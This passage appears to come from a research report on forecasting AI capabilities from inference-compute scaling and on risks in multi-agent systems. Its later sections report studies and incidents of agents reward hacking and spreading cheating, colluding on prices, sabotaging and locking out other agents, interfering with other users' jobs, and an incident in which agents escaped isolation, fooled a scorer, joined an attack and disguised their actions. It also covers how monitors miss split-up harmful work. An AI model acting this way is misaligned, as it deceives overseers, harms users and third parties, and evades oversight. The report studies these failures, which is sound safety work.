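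A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Suppose the best fit is α = 0.5 and β = 1. The average success rate is then one in three, but many tasks have rates near zero. Projected coverage is 73% with 10 attempts, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

A few attempts reveal almost nothing about rare successes. For example, a model might attempt two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On both, it has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 tasks on any attempt. It can't solve the other 20 in benchmark A, but in benchmark B it solves each of them once in 1,000 attempts on average. The table gives the expected number of tasks solved at least once.

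| Attempts per task | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 81.9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 92.6 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 100 |

If the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of the 20 hard tasks in benchmark B, there is an 82% chance that all 200 attempts fail, so the evaluator usually can't tell the two benchmarks apart. An evaluator who fitted a beta distribution would favor B whichever benchmark they had, because the distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero and therefore always predicts that the model will eventually solve every task.

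With many more tasks of the same kind, the evaluator could tell A from B. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* proves that in other cases no number of tasks is enough. For example, the tasks in one benchmark might have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those in another have only six different success rates. With the right six rates, both benchmarks give exactly the same distribution of successes in 10 attempts per task. After 1,000 attempts per task, about one task in a thousand remains unsolved on the first benchmark and practically none on the second.

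The same paper gives limits that don't require assuming any particular distribution. If an evaluator knows only that 30% of tasks remain unsolved after 10 attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 could be anywhere from practically zero (if all tasks are equally hard) to 30% (if the unsolved ones are impossible).

### How coverage forecasts have performed

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested three forecasting methods against real results. They used 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming contests, competition math and a collection of harmful requests. Each method used only a small sample of these attempts to predict coverage for up to about 1,000 attempts.

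The most common method fits a straight line to coverage against the number of attempts, both on logarithmic scales. It did badly and often predicted coverage above 100%. One reason is that a power law usually holds only for large numbers of attempts, so a line fitted to smaller numbers has the wrong slope. The coverage estimates for different numbers of attempts also come from the same set of attempts, so they are much less informative than the same number of independent measurements.

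A second method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the measured success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution. It consistently underestimated coverage at large budgets. The most accurate method fits the beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. In an idealized version of the problem, the best number of attempts for a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest when p = 1/(2k). To forecast coverage at k = 1,000 attempts, an evaluator should therefore concentrate on tasks that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. In benchmark B from the example above, 150 attempts at each of the 20 hard tasks would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The procedure worked well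 in simulations with a few very hard tasks among many easy ones, but its separate contribution was hard to measure on the real data.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* reports less favorable results for the same approach. It used some of the same records to calculate the range of forecasts that would fit the results of 16 attempts per problem, even if the supply of similar problems were unlimited. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible failure rate after 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the two math combinations narrowed to about 3%.

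The beta distribution did worst on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The forecast remaining failure rate was more than 85 times too low, probably because a smooth curve fitted to 126 easier problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. The error in coverage was only about 0.2 percentage points, but it would matter much more for a job that fails unless every part succeeds, such as a long proof.

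These tests cover only independent attempts with a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which an attempt uses the results of earlier ones, for example by repairing a program after reading its errors. Most agents, tree searches and teams work this way. Kazdan and colleagues also can't measure success rates below about one in 10,000 with their data, while a large developer may need forecasts for far more than 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a related problem by extrapolating from the extreme end of the distribution.

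A forecast may also become outdated when developers train the model further, since coverage can fall even as single attempts succeed more often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting coverage at several attempt counts, up to 256.

### Extending the curve of a long run

To forecast a single long run, evaluators extend the capability curve. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, performance rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, which suggests a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar line from a model in which reasoning is a random search through a network of skills. This may explain the pattern, but evaluators still have to measure how steep the line is and how far it extends.

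An error in the estimated slope causes a larger forecast error the further the curve is extrapolated. Suppose a system scores 50% with 10 million tokens and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase, but the data are also consistent with a gain of 7 or 13. The forecast for 1 billion tokens is 70%, with a range from 64% to 76%. Even this range assumes that the gain per tenfold increase stays constant.

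Many performance curves don't continue their early trend at larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that none of their six models had leveled off at the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. In the runs without feedback, five of the six had leveled off by 5 million tokens, although a line through the early part of their curves would have predicted further gains. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. An evaluator who set the budget by where the older models leveled off would have stopped the newer ones too soon.

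A flat curve can also have opposite causes. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview leveled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps.

The best way to divide the budget also changes with its size. Ten short runs beat one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath. Small-budget tests on FrontierMath would therefore have favored one long run, although splitting the budget worked slightly better on average at the maximum tested.

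How evaluators count tokens matters less. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that counting cached text shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale but does not change its long-run shape, because the context window limits how much cached text a step can include. A slope measured with one kind of count is therefore still useful with the other.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well the start of a run predicts the rest in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. Most of the study was about model training, where a forecaster saw the first fifth of a curve. On smooth curves, the best language model's error was about 66% lower than the error from repeating the last observed value. No method could reliably tell in advance that a training run would fail.

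For autonomous research agents, forecasts of a single run's progress were no better than assuming that its score would stay where it was. With several runs of the same task, forecasters could rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and actual order. Small-budget runs may therefore help an operator decide which tasks to give a larger budget, even if nobody can predict what a particular run will achieve.

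### How many tokens longer tasks need

An evaluator can also estimate the token budget a task needs from the time a skilled person would take to do it. AISI compared this time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. In both sets, tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

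Suppose the shortest successful run on a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. By this rule, a 40-hour task would need between 26 million (2 million × 40^0.7) and 80 million. A model would then almost certainly fail a test that stops at 10 million tokens, whatever the model's ability. In practice, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

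AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted power law. Even an exponent of 1 gives only a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour, while going from thousands to millions is an increase of at least 100-fold. The rule's figures are useful only as rough orders of magnitude.

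The power law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and a typical run can need many more. It may also underestimate how fast token use grows with task length. Long tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows are never solved, so they are missing from the data, and the long tasks that do appear may need unusually few tokens for their length. AISI reports considerable variation around the trend and has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

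### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI also measured how the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, depends on the token budget. For the best current models, the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

In both cases the budget grew 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sixfold or sevenfold. The number of tokens a task needs rises at most in proportion to its length, so if a lack of tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold. Many of the longer tasks must therefore have failed for other reasons.

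The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, says that the longest task in the collection took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The earlier post also says that horizons could not be calculated without the 2.5-million-token cap, because the newest models solved nearly every task. The later estimates use a penalized fit, a statistical method that can give a finite answer in such cases.

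The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For leading models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a hypothetical doubling time of four months would become two and a half months.

The 60% figure compares two budgets over a different, more recent period than AISI's better-known estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months, so it would be a mistake to combine the two and conclude that horizons double every 2.9 months. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 for models released since late 2024, using 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had also found that two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of the older trend, so the doubling time at the small budget may have changed too.

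Even with a fixed budget, AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months later on. Over a year, a two-hour horizon would grow to under six hours at the earlier rate and almost 12 at the later one. Leaving out any one model changes the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single release. The forecast still depends on which period's growth rate the forecaster expects to continue.

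Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found that the token budget has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens per task. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Part of this increase probably comes from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because rerunning only the failures gives the model another chance at them while its earlier successes still count.

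### Forecasts for better scaffolds and future models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made forecasts in February 2025 that are now old enough to check. It predicts benchmark scores from the release dates of leading models in two steps. A straight line relates a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and an S-shaped curve relates that rating to a benchmark score.

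In a test on older results from 38 models and six benchmarks, the method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast based on release date alone. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

To account for the scaffold's effect, Pimpale and colleagues made two versions of the forecast. The low-elicitation version used only results from their own simple scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation version added the best publicly reported results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

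The table shows their forecasts for January 2026. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench measures machine learning research on a scale where 1 is human expert level.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, described earlier, provides a check on the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Its three models resolved 76.1% of the issues on average, and the best resolved 76.8%, so all three must have resolved at least about 75%. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The low forecast was therefore about 20 points below what a leading model could do by January 2026. The high forecast was about ten points above that result, but a more heavily tuned system may have come closer to 87%.

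Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error, noting that reasoning models such as o1 could make progress faster than forecast. They had fitted the trend almost entirely to models that developers had improved through larger training runs, and the assumption that training would stay much the same did not hold.

Their intervals were also wide for some milestones. The central forecast for expert-level performance on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. With high elicitation, the central forecast for a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with an interval of almost two years. With low elicitation, it was January 2028.

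Progress in scaffolds is hard to predict separately from progress in models. The data points in the high-elicitation forecast come from different models in different scaffolds, so its trend combines both. If developers had already found most of the easy improvements to scaffolds by 2025, the trend would overstate later gains. Predicting the best design for a given model is no easier. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicted the wrong team architecture for all three newer models they tried.

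Broad comparisons between models seem to hold across scaffolds better than exact scores do. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six open models on several benchmarks and found that strong models generally stayed strong, but exact rankings changed with the scaffold and the subject. Forecasters can therefore be somewhat confident that a much stronger model will stay ahead, but not that two similar models will keep their order.

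### Variation between runs and between tasks

Forecasts usually predict an average over many runs, and a single run can differ greatly from that average. In AISI's tests with up to 100 million tokens per run, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

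This variation affects what evaluators count as a capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a system's reach if the system solves it in at least two of five runs. A system that solves a task 30% of the time meets this standard 47% of the time. It fails all five runs 17% of the time, and an evaluator might then conclude that it can't do the task.

Costs also vary between runs, and some runs in AISI's March 2026 tests cost several times the average. AISI reports that costs also varied widely at its partner Irregular, where the average run cost less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most harder ones, and nearly $100 on a few. An operator who budgets for the average run would therefore cut off some of the expensive runs, including some that might have succeeded late.

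A model can score higher on average than its predecessor and still do worse on some tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models both solve a task half the time and each makes five attempts, the newer one will have fewer successes 38% of the time. Others may be real, since further training can make a model worse at some things. Either way, a forecast that a benchmark score will rise by ten points is a weak basis for predicting success on a particular task. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research on training compute that similarly found overall scores predictable but performance on individual tasks unpredictable.

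### Runs that are too long to test in advance

Researchers disagree more about how far a forecast can replace a test than about whether to forecast. Brown, the OpenAI researcher, argues that safety evaluations should project how performance will rise with inference compute. He notes that these evaluations typically cost less than $100 per run or task, while a government could easily spend $10 million. That is a 100,000-fold difference, or five tenfold increases. Over that distance, the forecast in the earlier example would have a range of 15 points either way because its slope is uncertain, even if the curve stayed straight.

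Brown also says the only way to know for sure what a system will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is developing methods to forecast expensive runs from cheaper ones, but still lists whether this can be done as an open question.

The evidence so far mainly supports predicting average performance over many tasks, within perhaps a tenfold or hundredfold increase in budget. The evidence for predicting a single long run is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that one research agent's early scores were not useful for predicting its later progress. A month-long run may also depend on things that hardly matter in the first hour, such as notes that the agent has summarized many times.

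On some long tasks, scores at smaller budgets show no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours before they found a proof. A test that scored only complete proofs would have recorded zero at every budget below that, and linear extrapolation from those scores would have wrongly predicted zero at 88 hours.

Running a month-long test in full takes a month even if evaluators run several copies at once, and ten copies may still leave an interval as wide as the one for Cooling Tower. The model can also change in the meantime. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a network that the version AISI first tested could not, so results for the first version were soon out of date.

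Brown also suggests that very expensive runs can show what ordinary users will be able to do later, since a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. This replaces a forecast from cheap runs with a measurement, but it assumes that later models will be able to do the same things cheaply. In Brown's example, the price would have to fall 10,000-fold in a year, far more than a steady fivefold decline would achieve. And if newer models do worse on some tasks, a few of the abilities seen in today's expensive runs may take longer to become cheap than the average trend suggests.

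## How larger agent systems behave

Developers usually test a model's safety one agent at a time, by sending it harmful requests or watching what it does on a single task. Operators may then run thousands of copies of that model, use software to pick the best results, and have the agents work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." A larger system gives rare faults more chances to occur, its search can find answers that fool the selection software, and its agents can influence each other.

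### Rare faults in large runs

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, in one action out of 10,000. If its actions are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in n actions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n. This is 10% for 1,000 actions, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.9% for 100,000. The formula is the same as for coverage, with mistakes in place of solved tasks.

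A test of 1,000 actions misses a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions nine times out of ten. A tester needs about 30,000 actions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Recent runs are much larger. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, so if one message in 10,000 had contained a harmful instruction, there would have been about 270.

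A mistake may do no harm if another agent catches it in time. The 63% figure also depends on the actions being independent, but mistakes within one run often occur together. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games that contained a way to cheat. The models often needed several games to discover it, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again. The result covers only three models, with 20 runs each.

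Clustering leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged but makes them harder to find in testing. If the mistakes in the example came in bursts of 100, only about 1% of runs with 10,000 actions would contain any. A tester who made 20 such runs would see no mistakes 82% of the time, and the operator would later get an occasional run with 100.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. When 30 agents started a software project at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system that could handle a limited number of jobs, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If one agent makes a mistake in a given situation, many copies are therefore likely to make it at once. Anthropic expects more variety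 in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

The rate of bad behavior also depends heavily on the request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the safest model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

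The single answers used the model's most likely wording and the repeated ones used random sampling, so the two conditions differ in sampling method as well as number of answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful. If this judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's errors were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

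Making 10,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. If the altered model writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as one thousandth. With this method, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples.

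### Forecasting behavior that a test never shows

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* goes a step further and predicts what will happen with many more requests than the test included. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. If request i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one such answer to n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

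Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability among n requests falls as a power of n, and fits this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the worst request in a hundred produces the behavior with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases in the number of requests shrink it to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore produce the behavior about once in 2,400 answers, although a test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have shown nothing.

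The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the requests, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test requests.

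A developer can use such forecasts to judge whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but for little more. Most of the tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, and the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

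An additional difficulty for agents is that the formula allows requests to differ in risk but treats the answers as independent once those risks are known. It doesn't account for an agent that keeps cheating after the first time, or for a misleading file that every agent in a team reads. The researchers tested whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, with good results, but only in multiple-choice questions.

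### When search finds flaws in the scorer

A search keeps the candidates that score best. If the scorer has a flaw, more attempts raise the chance that one will exploit it, for the same reason that best-of-N increasingly favors overrated answers as N grows. Researchers call getting a high score without doing the intended work reward hacking.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on visible tests overstate the quality of programs written by agents. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each required feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding new requirements. For instance, a database program had to join two tables and group the results in a single query. The difference between the visible and hidden scores was the measure of overstatement.

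Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden tests, especially on large tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

The clearest case of selection came from AIDE, the tree-search agent described earlier, when it was asked to write a compiler. One branch of its search contained a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE instead chose a branch containing a table of memorized outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A search with a smaller budget might have stopped at the real compiler.

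Additional search did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden test scores on the benchmark as a whole, and in the worst cases the gap often grew. The gap can grow even when the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the hidden score from 50% to 70%, the gap widens from 10 to 25 points. Deliberate cheating was rare. Most low hidden scores came from features that worked alone but not together, an ordinary engineering fault that the visible tests did not detect. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

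Better tests helped on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

One agent's cheating can also spread to others in its team. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on programming tests that could be fooled. They then gave agents that had not been trained this way examples of programs the cheating models had written for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its own programs when given three examples and in 85% when given ten. The rates were 15% and 17% for Claude Opus 5, and less than 1% for GPT-5.5.

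GPT-5.5 seemed much less resistant to cheating when it could try again. It cheated during revision on 15% to 25% of the tasks where its first program failed, depending on the number of examples. Testing only first attempts would have missed almost all of this cheating.

Hu and colleagues also derive when cheating spreads from agent to agent. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed the tests, and a small share x of them cheat. Each agent then has about a kx chance of seeing a program that cheats. An agent that sees one copies the trick with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability u. The share of cheating programs in the next round is then about kθ/u times x. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, kθ/u is about 0.6 on easy tasks where u = 80%, so cheating dies out. On hard tasks where u = 20%, it is 2.5, and cheating spreads because there are few honest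 solutions to dilute it.

This fits their experiments, in which cheating persisted on hard tasks after the original source had left. However, the setting favored the spread of cheating, because the tests were easy to fool and the source models had studied documents about how such tests work before they learned to cheat. Sources without both stages of training passed on almost nothing.

### Why a team may act less safely than one agent

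Agents can also make each other less careful even when none of them cheats. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks, but followed ethical rules less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*.

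One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so catching 27 cases without a single false alarm would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

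The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole task with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. Each comparison used the same model for both setups, with about 30 runs per setup. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

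The models' order changed on another task, a program that recommends news articles, where the agents had to weigh the number of views against the share of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Both a single agent's behavior and a team's behavior on a different task were therefore poor guides to how a team would behave.

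Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. Agents in the team less often tested the finished program or noticed harm to patients. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to fix it if it lay outside their own part of the work. They often explained the problem away or left it to another agent.

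The table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught by each arrangement compared with the basic team, in percentage points and averaged over the models. The middle column shows the increase that remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after adjustment | Share explained |
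|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change any file. The document was a safety specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious. Using the safety lead and the specification together was the most reliable option on both software tasks, although with Opus 4.6 the news program still scored 8 points below the single agent's.

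Other remedies were unreliable. The group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task, but its average gain was not statistically significant. Review by a colleague, a specialist or the manager agent did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the system as a whole.

The adjusted figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. If the agents in a run happened to give more weight to patients' welfare, that might have led to both more testing and a more cautious program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the agents' behavior from their transcripts and had the outcome of each run beforehand. This could have biased its labels, even though it was instructed to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

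The tasks are also artificial, with goals that conflict by design. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, so a high score shows caution more than good judgment. On ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and mostly smaller for newer models. All the models came from Anthropic.

### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared one task. Increasingly, agents also interact while working for different users who share a calendar, a budget or a codebase. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent, using 77 simulated scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

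In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a high total score can hide unfair treatment of individual users.

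Messages between agents did not always help. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, probably because shared patient notes already contained what they needed. In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel in which one user had a special request. In at least 94% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases.

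Simple changes to the rules fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

The comparison favors the single agent, which saw every user's request in one place. Separate users may not want to share that much, and there may be nobody who can appoint a common agent or set the rules. The clinic result also shows that some of the gap came from unclear instructions, not from having several agents.

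### Collusion and sabotage

Anthropic tested how agents behave when they have reasons to cooperate against outsiders or to fight each other. Three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same price and resold them, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Cutting communication between agents therefore doesn't ensure that they compete.

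In a harsher experiment, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language. They did not know about each other at first, but soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to stop each other's programs and lock each other out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, in which the agents often cleaned up the damage and asked for a human decision. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

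The agents had extensive control over the computer, orders they could not all carry out, and four hours with no person to ask. Few operators would set up a system this way on purpose, though Anthropic says a case from real use inspired the experiment. The newest model behaved best, but capability did not guarantee restraint, since Mythos models often locked the other agents out before ending the conflict.

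Coordination can also fail without obvious signs. On a large game project with up to 80 agents, older Claude models wrote conflicting code that the team never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their work. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favored the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

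### Whether more compute makes oversight easier

Compute can be used to check agents as well as to run more of them. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewers blocked most of the cheating programs, but even the strictest ones rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more cheating through when they could see that a program had passed its tests. Reviews did not fix the problem on the sepsis task, which was a poor choice between two goals rather than a fake solution. The safety lead did better there, possibly because it was allowed to repair the program itself.

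Checkers that are copies of the model they check may share its blind spots. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends monitors from a different model family for this reason.

A second argument is that agents working in text leave a record that people can read. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI severely tested this argument. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

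Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, including who had assigned work to whom, from more than 70,000 messages and files. But about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions that agents had disguised, all on a small scale. Anderson adds that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and had once cleared the agents' message board without realizing what it was.

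People cannot read every message in the largest runs. At one minute each, the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes effort would take 45,000 hours to read. Software has to do most of the reading, and software that examines agents one at a time can miss a harmful job split into innocent-looking parts. Anderson describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers using Claude agents split up their work this way.

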